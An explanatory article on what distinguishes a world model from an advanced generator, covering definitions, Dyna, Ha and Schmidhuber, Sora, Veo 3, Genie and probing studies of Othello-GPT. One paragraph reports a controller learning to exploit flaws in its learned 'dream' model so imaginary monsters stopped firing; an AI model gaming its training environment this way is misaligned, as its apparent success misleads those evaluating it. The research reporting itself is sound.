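# What Separates a World Model from an Advanced Generator

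## Generators, world models and three kinds of question

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, usually including how it responds to actions. By 1990 researchers were building such models so that a machine could predict the results of its actions before taking them. Since 2024 companies have also used the name for systems that produce video and playable scenes. These systems are generators, which are models trained to produce outputs (video, text, game frames) that resemble their training data. A generator can produce convincing output without having learned the rules that govern what it depicts. Whether a particular generator also has a world model depends on how the term is defined, and researchers disagree about the definition.

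Suppose a video model starts from a still picture of a coffee cup near the edge of a table and a request to show a hand pushing it. The clip looks right. The cup tips, coffee runs across the wood, and a few drops fall from the edge. What would the model have to represent before anyone could say it had learned how cups behave?

What happens when a hand pushes a cup depends partly on how full the cup is, which the picture doesn't show because the cup is opaque. It also depends on the push, since a low, gentle push slides a cup while a hard push near the rim tips it. If the cup is empty, the table stays dry. One good clip of a spill doesn't show whether a model captures any of this, because a model that drew a spill every time a hand came near a cup would have produced the same clip.

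### States, actions and predictions

The facts about the cup and the table that matter for what happens next make up the *state*: where the cup stands, how much coffee is in it, how slippery the wood is, how fast everything is moving. An *observation* is what a camera or other sensor delivers, here a single picture, and it usually leaves part of the state out. An *action* is whatever the agent does, such as a push of a certain strength at a certain height. A *transition model* connects these. It is a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and an action:

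P(next state | state, action)

The vertical bar means "given". Given a full cup and a hard push near the rim, a good transition model puts most of the probability on states with coffee on the table. It puts none on those states if the cup is empty and the push is the same.

Since the coffee is out of sight, a model has to infer the cup's state from what happened earlier in the clip. If somebody filled the cup ten seconds before, it is probably still full. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this in the standard way, with an agent that holds a belief (a probability for each possible state) and updates it as observations come in.

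Applying the rule once predicts the next state. Feeding that state back in with the next action predicts the state after it, and a sequence made this way is called a *rollout*. Any error in a predicted state is also fed back in, where it can affect later predictions. For this reason, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates open-loop tests, in which a model predicts from a real history, from closed-loop tests, in which an agent acts on the history the model has generated. The paper reports that many models look strong in open-loop tests but do much worse in closed-loop tests.

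A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on the observations so far. "If a cup stands within five centimetres of the edge, nudge it inward" is a policy, and following it requires no prediction. A *planner* compares the predicted outcomes of possible actions and picks one. It might run separate rollouts for a gentle push, a hard push and leaving the cup alone, then choose the action whose rollout ends with a dry table. A planner therefore needs a model to run its rollouts on, and world models were originally used for this purpose.

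### How the name spread

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea of a world model in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), before the field of artificial intelligence had a name. He proposed that thinking has three steps: the nervous system translates outside events into internal patterns, the patterns interact, and the result is translated back into a movement or an expectation. In his account, an organism that carried a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and choose the best one before an event happened.

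Craik defined a model as a physical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, meaning that it works the same way in the respects under consideration. It need not look like the process. Kelvin's tide predictor is a set of pulleys on levers and looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the water at a given place. Generated video clearly resembles the events it shows, but it is an open question whether anything in the generator works the way those events do. Craik also expected any working model to break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it models.

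Early AI programmers built world models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that used such a model to answer questions about blocks on a table. Hand-built models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that "the world is its own best model", had given up on the approach.

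The other solution was to have the machine learn the model. Richard Sutton did this around 1990 with Dyna, a design for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna's world model as imitating the real world one step at a time, taking in a state and an action and returning a next state and a reward. It works like the transition model in the cup example, except that it also returns a reward.

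Sutton tested Dyna on a maze of 6 by 9 squares. After every real step, the program also learned from a fixed number of imaginary steps inside its learned model. Without imaginary steps, it learned only one more move on each trip through the maze, so halfway through the second trip it knew only the last move before the goal. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, it was generally following the best route by the fourth trip. In the same period, Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on controllers with an added module, called the world model, which learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term in AI to that early formulation.

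*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the phrase in deep learning. In one of its test games, built on *Doom*, the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The system had three parts. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. Another used the current numbers, the player's action and its own memory to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. A tiny controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters against several million in the networks, chose the moves. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the predictions, which they called a dream, and then put it into the real game. It survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, and the task counts as solved at 750.

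In that experiment, the controller learned to dodge even though the model was inaccurate about the number of monsters in the room. But in early runs it also learned to exploit the model by moving in ways that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing, which does not work in the real game. When the researchers turned the model's randomness almost off, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. A controller trained in that dream lasted 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps there and 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. More randomness made the dream harder and the exploits less effective, and the best real-game result came from a dream in which the controller scored only 918.

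In all of this work the world model served an agent, and the appearance of its predictions mattered little. That changed in February 2024, when OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* presented Sora, which generates up to a minute of video from a written prompt. The paper argued that scaling up such generators is a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Its examples included a man who eats a burger and leaves bite marks in it, though OpenAI conceded that Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong. Another demonstration showed two pirate ships fighting inside a cup. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the liquid churned realistically, but that the cup's rim rose out of the waves again after the camera had moved it out of the frame. It also asked whether Sora had learned a world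 model.

Sora's users gave it a prompt and waited for the clip, while later generators respond to input as they run. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces scenes that a user can walk through at 24 frames per second. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) defines world models as systems that let agents predict how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it. That is close to Sutton's usage, although the output is now a picture. Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, adds sound (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026), and Google opened it to subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

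Other companies define world models differently. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), from the video company Runway, says a world model builds an internal representation of an environment and uses it to simulate future events. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes world models as systems that generate, reconstruct and simulate "any possible world". Runway has since extended the term beyond the physical world. Its *Introducing Solaris* (2026) announces an "Interface World Model", which draws the screens of apps and websites frame by frame as a person clicks on them, with no program code underneath. These product announcements show how widely the definitions now differ, but a company's definition of a world model is not evidence that its product contains one.

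Yu and colleagues count six kinds of object that now go by the name. The table applies each of them to the cup.

| Kind of object | What it would produce for the cup | What researchers typically measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned environment model | The next state, and often a reward, for a given push | How well policies do when they learn or plan with it |
| Latent imagination model | A long rollout in a compressed code of its own | Quality of those rollouts, and control |
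| Future-video predictor | The frames likely to come next | Picture quality, meaning, physical plausibility |
| Interactive neural simulator | Frames that respond to each push as it comes | Whether long rollouts hold together and rank policies correctly |
| Latent predictive representation | An abstract description of the coming scene, with no picture | Usefulness for planning and for other tasks |
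| Synthetic-data engine or executable planner | Clips of cup handling for training a robot, or a plan for it to carry out | Whether the robot improves, or can execute the plan |

The kinds overlap. Ha and Schmidhuber's system fits both of the first two rows, and an action-conditioned video predictor becomes an interactive simulator when someone uses it as one. Yu and colleagues partly attribute the spread of the name "world model" to the available data. Researchers train on video because it is plentiful, while recordings of different actions taken from the same starting point are scarce.

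Yu and colleagues see two readings of "world model" behind the six kinds. In the narrow reading, a world model predicts the results of actions and how good those results would be. In the broad reading, it is any model that predicts or generates future states of the world, in whatever form. They accept both readings and object only when someone treats evidence that a model meets the broad one as proof that it meets the narrow one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has proposed sorting world models by function instead, into renderers that make pixels, simulators that predict states and planners that propose actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that this scheme sorts outputs, and that a single internal model might supply all three.

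### Three questions about one cup

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of question a model must answer to count as a world model. There are at least three kinds, and they are easy to confuse.

*What will the camera see next?* is a question of prediction from observation, and a model can answer it from the way such clips usually continue. Suppose people push full cups gently and empty cups hard. In the recordings, spills will then seldom follow hard pushes. A model that has learned this pattern will predict a dry table after a hard push, and it will usually be right.

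*What would a hard push cause?* A robot is about to shove the cup without having checked what is in it. The pattern in the clips no longer helps, because it came from people who knew how full their cups were and pushed accordingly. The robot needs a prediction of what follows when the push is set from outside, regardless of what usually accompanies a push. Setting an action in this way is an *intervention*. The same model would predict that shoving is safe, despite its excellent record on the clips.

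*Would yesterday's cup have stayed upright if the hand had pushed half as hard?* This is a *counterfactual* question about one past case. The cup tipped over, which is evidence of how full it was and how much friction there was between it and the table, and the answer has to hold those facts fixed while changing only the push. A model might predict the effects of pushes correctly on average and still have no way to answer this question.

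The literature often uses "counterfactual" loosely. Parker-Holder and Fruchter, for instance, call it "counterfactual" when a user changes the weather in a Genie 3 scene or adds a new character. In the terms above, those are interventions, since nobody is asking how a particular past episode would have gone. Yu and colleagues avoid the word for that reason.

### Five answers

Some of the proposed accounts define what a world model is, and others give a way to find out whether a system has one. An operational definition does both by defining a concept through the test or procedure used to decide whether it applies. The five main answers, applied to the video model and its cup, are as follows.

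1. Good generation is enough: if the clips stay convincing over a wide enough range of cups, tables and pushes, the model has learned how cups behave.
2. The model must contain the right internal structure, some part of it that stands for the cup and its contents and changes as they change.
3. It must support counterfactual reasoning, so that it can tell what would have happened to this very cup under a different push.
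4. Its predictions must obey the laws of the domain, which rules out coffee that vanishes in mid-air however good the picture looks.
5. It must be useful for decisions, which means that a person or a machine can use its predictions to evaluate, choose or improve what to do with the cup.

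## The view that a good enough generator is a world model

People who hold this view usually infer that a system could not keep producing convincing footage unless it had learned something about how the world works. Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023), by Anastasis Germanidis, applied this reasoning to Gen-2, which generates short clips. Germanidis wrote that Gen-2 had developed "some understanding of physics and motion" in order to make realistic videos, which made it a "very early and limited" form of general world model. It still struggled with complex camera or object movements.

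Two months later, OpenAI made a similar case for Sora, citing abilities that emerged in training. When the camera moves, people and objects shift consistently through three-dimensional space. They often, though not always, persist after being hidden or leaving the frame. Given a caption mentioning Minecraft, Sora rendered the game's world and controlled the player at the same time. Sora has no components designed specifically to handle space or objects, so OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". In support, it showed clips generated from identical inputs at successive stages of training, which got much better as training compute increased. OpenAI gave examples of each ability but no failure rates.

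Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, put the idea into two formulas. They treat a video generator as a world model F joined to a renderer R:

next state = F(state, input)

next frame = R(next state)

If generators work like this, each one contains a transition model, and the video only displays the states that model predicts. But Yue and colleagues say that the state is implicit and that in practice a single network maps the inputs straight to video. So the formulas are a way of thinking about a generator, and we need separate evidence that a generator works that way.

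### Why good prediction might require a model

The best-known argument for this view is about text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that ...". He accepted that this is statistics, but argued that to compress the patterns in what people write, a model has to capture whatever about people creates them, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas.

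Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. Hidden causes produce the data. A clip of a cup depends on how full the cup was, and a paragraph depends on what its writer believed.
2. The best possible predictor has to track whatever about those causes affects the future. If two histories lead to different futures, a predictor that treats them alike will be wrong about at least one.
3. Training pushes a model towards that predictor.
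4. A strong generator therefore carries a model of the causes.

The claim about training has a mathematical basis. At each token, a language model in training receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities all equal the true probabilities given the text so far. Sora instead learns to restore clean patches of video from noisy ones, and it can extend a clip backwards in time as well as forwards. The same reasoning still applies, because the best possible restoration also depends on which clips are likely.

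### What an optimal predictor has to store

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote Sutskever's remark and call the intuition natural but not formal. They formalize it using computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction.

Their simplest example is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1), and then starts again. It has three hidden states, one for each step that could be next. An observer who starts watching partway through sees only the digits and has to work out where in the cycle the machine is. At first each state has probability 1/3. Suppose a 0 appears. Either a 0 was due, which had to print a 0, or a coin flip was due, which had a 1/2 chance of printing one, so the first possibility is now twice as likely as the second. The machine has since moved on one step,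 so the probability is 2/3 that a 1 is due next and 1/3 that a 0 is.

The general rule multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance that the machine, from that state, prints the observed digit and moves to a given new state. The sum of these products over the old states, divided by the total probability of that digit, is the new probability of the given state. The rule gives the following results for the first two digits.

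| Digits seen | 0 due | 1 due | Coin flip due | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After 01 and after 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that only had to predict that digit could treat the two histories as the same. But if a 0 follows, the histories become 010, which is always followed by 0, and 100, which is always followed by 1. A model that had discarded the difference between 01 and 10 would then have to guess. Training on the next token alone can therefore reward a model for keeping information about the more distant future.

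The machine has three states, but the ideal observer needs seven, one for each row of the table. Shai and colleagues stress that prediction requires more than knowing how the data arise, because the predictor must also infer the source's current state.

To see whether real networks store such beliefs, they trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences from machines they had designed. One machine had three hidden states and could print three different letters. For each input, they calculated the correct belief and recorded 64 numbers from the network's last layer, then fitted a linear map from the numbers to the belief. The correct beliefs form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the mapped numbers reproduced it. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It was still there when the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of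 the data and tested it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

Another machine printed two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. Someone watching the output can arrive at 36 different beliefs about the machine's state, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The network still represented those beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in the next-digit odds much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

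These results are good evidence for the argument in a small setting, where the machines had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols. Shai and colleagues point out that with natural language, the full set of beliefs would not fit inside the network, so it could at best store a compressed version. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs to compare that version with. The researchers didn't test whether the network uses the stored beliefs to work out the next ones.

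### What video generators can do

For video, the broadest favourable evidence comes from Google DeepMind's tests of its own model Veo 3, released in July 2025. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model a picture as its first frame and a written instruction, and it generated eight seconds of video. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no extra training for any task. They generated 18,384 videos. On each of 62 of the tasks, they ran Veo 3 twelve times and judged the results by eye. Here are some of the tasks related to physics, with the published rates converted to counts.

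| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Zoom in on a person at a window, then return to the same view | 12 |
| Roll a mirrored ball through a room with correct reflections | 12 |
| Roll a glass ball through a room with the image inside it upside down | 11 |
| Release a rock in water | 10 |
| Release a bottle cap in water | 7 |
| Drop objects on Earth | 6 |
| Drop the same objects on the Moon | 6 |
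| Light a Bunsen burner under a material | 3 |
| Get a walnut out of an aquarium with a tool | 11 |
| Do so without anything passing through the glass | 1 |

A released object can do little except sink or float, so the bottle cap floating in seven of twelve clips would mean little alone. But the rock sank ten times, while the cap can have sunk at most five times, which suggests that the outcome depended on the object. This evidence is still limited to one scene for each object and a dozen clips.

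Judging the walnut clips by their results alone can be misleading. A tool brought the walnut out in eleven clips, but in ten of them something passed through solid glass on the way. Wiedemer and colleagues also list outright failures. In one, a falling glass didn't break and then righted itself on the floor. In another, a golf ball passed through the neck of a vase that was too narrow for it.

They measured seven other tasks more systematically, none of them a physics task. In one, a red circle had to reach a green one through a maze, and a program checked every frame for illegal moves. Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% and its predecessor Veo 2 solved 14%. Veo 3 did less well on visual analogies. It could complete a pattern in which an object changed colour or size, but when the object had to be rotated or reflected, it did worse than the one in three expected from guessing.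 It tended to turn or flip the object about the wrong axis.

A language model rewrites users' prompts before Veo 3 receives them, and it may deserve some of the credit for the results. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku task. For the mazes, they checked that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably find the route from the picture. They regard their success rates as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, because the results depend so much on how the prompt is worded. In a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on familiar shapes and by 64 on random ones. That spread could equally mean that Veo 3's ability is inconsistent.

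Consistency is harder to maintain in interactive systems, because a user can look away from something and then look back. Genie 3 generates its scenes one frame at a time, taking into account earlier frames and the user's movements. It has no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, which other methods store to keep a scene consistent. Even so, Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view, that worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes, and that the system's visual memory reaches back about a minute. They call this consistency an emergent capability, much as OpenAI did with Sora.

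Genie 4, announced in October 2026, can sustain a consistent scene for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026). gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) reports that longer sessions still produce noticeable visual flaws. But Genie 4's generator works with other models. Hadsell and colleagues explain that one of Google's Gemini models anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, while others supply reasoning that helps keep it coherent.

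Runway's latest system also gets help, from a written description in which the user lists the scene, the characters and the "laws" that govern them (*Introducing GWM Worlds 2*, 2026). One example specifies that gravity works as on Earth, so leaves lie flat on the wet pavement. The generator still has to turn those words into plausible motion, but the text holds part of the state for it. These newer systems are more capable than Genie 3, but the outside help makes it harder to attribute their coherence to what a generator learned from video.

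### Where the argument can fail

The argument from optimal prediction applies to predictors, but the companies demonstrate their models with generated clips. A viewer can judge from a clip whether it is plausible, but not whether the model has the probabilities right. A model that draws a spill every time a hand comes near a cup might satisfy viewers, but the mistake would increase its penalty in training.

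The argument applies to an optimal generator, and real training stops short of the optimum. A generator with a low average penalty can therefore still lack a part of the world model that somebody needs. Suppose that the contents of a cup matter in one clip out of 10,000, and that ignoring them raises the penalty on that clip by one bit. The average penalty then rises by only 0.0001 bits per clip, which gives the model almost no training signal to correct the omission.

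The best predictor also depends on the training data. Suppose the people in the clips push full cups gently and empty cups hard. The best predictor then tracks whether a cup is full, as the argument requires, but it infers this partly from how hard the person pushes. It therefore misjudges what will happen when a robot shoves a cup without checking whether it is full. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a video model to choose actions, and it arises even if training works perfectly.

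A predictor also doesn't need details of the causes that make no difference in the data. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden machines can produce the same stream of tokens, and they expect a network to learn the smallest. A cup that slides only a short way may be heavy, or it may be on rough wood. If the clips never show which, a single number for how hard the cup is to move predicts as well as separate numbers for weight and friction. The single number stops working once somebody moves the cup to a smooth glass shelf.

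Defenders can answer much of this by pointing to the scale and variety of the data. A shortcut that works in one kitchen fails in another, so a model trained on enough kitchens would need many shortcuts. At some point it is simpler to track the causes, which is the point of Sutskever's remark about compression. If the data also includes clips in which somebody fills a cup and then knocks it hard with an elbow, a model has to separate the effect of the contents from the effect of the push to predict both kinds of clip. Sutskever also expected good predictors to reach beyond their data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". His example was a language model that could guess how a person wiser than anyone in its training data would behave. Wiedemer and colleagues cite the jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 as a sign of how fast such abilities are growing.

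This is a good reply when the added data break the shortcut, and experiments on worlds with known rules can show how often they do. It fails when the new data repeat the old pattern. A million more videos of careful people in kitchens would still link hard pushes with empty cups. Footage of different actions taken from the same starting point would help, but Yu and colleagues describe such footage as scarce. Interactive worlds can't easily fill the gap. Thousands of users may try different actions in the same Genie scene, but the generator produces the outcomes, so they can't reveal where it is wrong about real cups.

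## The view that a world model is a structure inside the system

A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a complete list, yet it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use this example to explain why they look for world models inside a network and not in its output. People want to know whether a network that performs well on tests will also perform well on cases unlike them, and that depends on how the network produces its answers. On this view, the video model has a world model if some part of it represents the cup and its contents and the clip depends on that part.

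### From a living room to a floor plan

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate their definition with a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is the real living room, and a camera image of it is the network's input. The network turns the image into activations (the values of its internal units) and then turns the activations into signals for the motors. The world model is the robot's position on a floor plan, which is far simpler than the room.

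There are two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. Somebody could look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan. Or somebody could run the camera image partway through the network and read the position from the activations. The network contains the world model if both ways give the same answer, at least to a good approximation:

φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the room, α is the camera, f is the first part of the network, g reads the position from the activations, and φ is the direct step from room to plan.

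| Part of the definition | Robot vacuum | Video model with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| World | The living room | The kitchen |
| Input | A camera image | The frames so far |
| Output | Signals to the motors | The next frames |
| World model | The robot's position on a floor plan | How full the cup is |

Both φ and g have to be simple. Otherwise one could choose any g, define φ as g's output, and the equation would always hold. Researchers often require g to be linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the activations. It is harder to say what makes φ simple, because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest allowing any φ that a person can understand, and human labellers can often supply its values.

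To find g, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a feature from a network's activations. The linear map that Shai and colleagues fitted from activations to beliefs was a probe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but they may do so for uninteresting reasons, so the definition has further conditions.

Information found in a network's activations may already have been in the input. The coffee level in a glass cup, for example, is visible in the frame, so we learn little about the network by finding that level in its activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model *learned* only if it can't be extracted directly from the input by a function as simple as the one that extracts it from the activations. Inputs can contain more than they appear to. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear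 model of geography and social relations. The mathematician Floris Takens also proved that a few successive readings of one quantity usually contain a distorted copy of a system's whole state. For a state of n numbers, 2n + 1 readings are enough. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, so five readings of the angle are normally enough.

The task may also have required the network to hold the information. For example, a network trained to rate the mood of reviews will represent mood somewhere in its activations. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can extract it from the output. Video generators have difficulty meeting this condition because their output is a picture of the world. A network that has to draw a cup in a certain place can be expected to have an internal record of the cup's position. A record of how full an opaque cup is, held before anything spills,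 would be better evidence of an emergent world model.

Finally, the network may hold the information without using it. One set of activations could contain a perfect floor plan while the motors depend entirely on another set. With enough activations, some weighted sum will probably match some simple feature of the world by chance. A *causal* world model has to determine at least one aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing that unit at zero made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones, so the unit determined the mood of the review without determining each character.

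A world model may also be *local*, meaning that it works only for some states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems.

The definition covers states but leaves actions to future work, so it doesn't require a transition model. *MetaOthello* (2026) adopts the same sense of "world model" and distinguishes it from the one used in reinforcement learning. A system can have a world model in one sense but not the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the systems Ha and Schmidhuber called world models don't necessarily contain one under this definition. Conversely, a video model could keep an accurate record of the coffee in the cup, use it to draw gentle pushes correctly, and still get hard pushes wrong.

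### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known search for such a structure used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs elsewhere on the board, which earlier moves may have changed several times.

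*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, and each of the 60 playable squares was just a word in its vocabulary. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people.

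On new games, the first version's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

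They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe, a two-layer network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer of the Othello-GPT trained on random games. Its error rate was 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained Othello-GPT, so its low error rate depended on what Othello-GPT had learned.

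The most important experiment tested whether the network used this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the network finish its prediction. Later layers also draw on the unedited record of earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit from layer to layer. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged by the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized which moves go with those boards, because they could not occur in its training games.

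A two-layer probe can do some computing of its own, which left doubt about how much of the board was in the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by labeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy. Editing also became simpler, since adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner. The predicted moves then changed to match the edited board, with an average of 0.10 errors.

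To find how much of that accuracy could come from the list of moves alone, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the board from who had placed each disc, ignoring later changes of colour. This gave 80% accuracy for black, white and empty. A linear probe for those labels reached only 74%, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks colour changes. With the labels that Nanda and colleagues used, the simple prediction reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The probe closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the simple prediction and a perfect score. To do this, the network would have to work out the colour changes from the moves, so the result is strong evidence that it has learned to represent the board.

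Othello-GPT's internal board only partly explains how it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal by then, so a shortcut could be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the moves in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

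Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe the network's individual units with short rules about the board, and succeeded for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. They then switched off the units for one pattern that makes a move legal. At least for squares away from the centre, the move's probability collapsed about ten times as often in positions where that pattern made the move legal as in positions where a different pattern did. But it collapsed in only 7.7% of the test cases, so other mechanisms must contribute.

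Some of the rules are crude. One unit that Singh and colleagues describe responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then shifts the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. It does this regardless of who owned B4 and C4 beforehand, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other units have to correct it. Such a mixture of rules is not the single compact procedure that some people expect a world model to be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for such mixtures and treat an approximate match as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a system's behaviour.

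There is less evidence about how well these networks handle change. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. After training on all the random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when predicting a single move. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2% on random games and between about 22% and 37% on games played by people.

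In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules of Othello inside Othello-GPT. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped no pieces or belonged to the other player's turn. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses this information. They also cite a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that the version trained on human games can treat the same board as different states when different moves led to it.

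### Maps and their users

Philosophers of mind would describe the board in Othello-GPT as a candidate for a *structural representation*. A street map is a standard example, because the relations between the marks on the paper match the relations between the streets. Robert Cummins, Nicholas Shea and Paweł Gładziejewski have developed versions of this idea, which is close to Craik's "relation-structure". The match must also be used, just as a map must be consulted to guide anyone. Shea requires the system to exploit the correspondence, so the relations inside it must affect what it does. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, cites Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski for a similar requirement, that a structural representation be causally relevant and usable.

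This resembles the causal condition but puts more weight on relations. A network could store the contents of 64 squares as 64 unrelated facts. To have a map of the board, it must also use information about which squares are next to each other or in a line. Othello-GPT has units that respond to rows and diagonals, which is some evidence that it uses such information, although each unit covers only its own part of the board.

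Using a map is also different from being able to make one. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about those places. When both receive reports on which passages connect the places in a new environment, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference. Similarly, finding a usable model of kitchens inside a video generator wouldn't show that the generator could form a model of an unfamiliar place from a few minutes of footage.

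### Understanding before prediction

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also puts internal structure first, but its definition covers how the world changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with limited computing resources. Compression means keeping the physical and causal information in a video and discarding irrelevant detail such as lighting and camera noise. The paper treats generation and simulation as results of a good compressed representation, not as the goal.

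The laboratory concludes that a system should work out what is happening and why before predicting what will happen next. For the cup, it should infer how full it is, what would make it tip, and which uncertainties matter if somebody pushes it. The system then uses predictions to check and improve this understanding and to support decisions. A good world model could draw ugly frames, but it would have to track the coffee.

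The laboratory argues for this order of priorities but doesn't test it experimentally. It proposes evaluating such a model by whether the internal state helps with control, explanation and intervention. That depends partly on what the system can do, so looking inside the network would not be enough.

### Are correspondences too cheap?

With enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any complicated object corresponds to almost anything else, so critics can say that finding a world inside a network is no achievement. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this danger and respond by restricting the mappings and adding the conditions described above.

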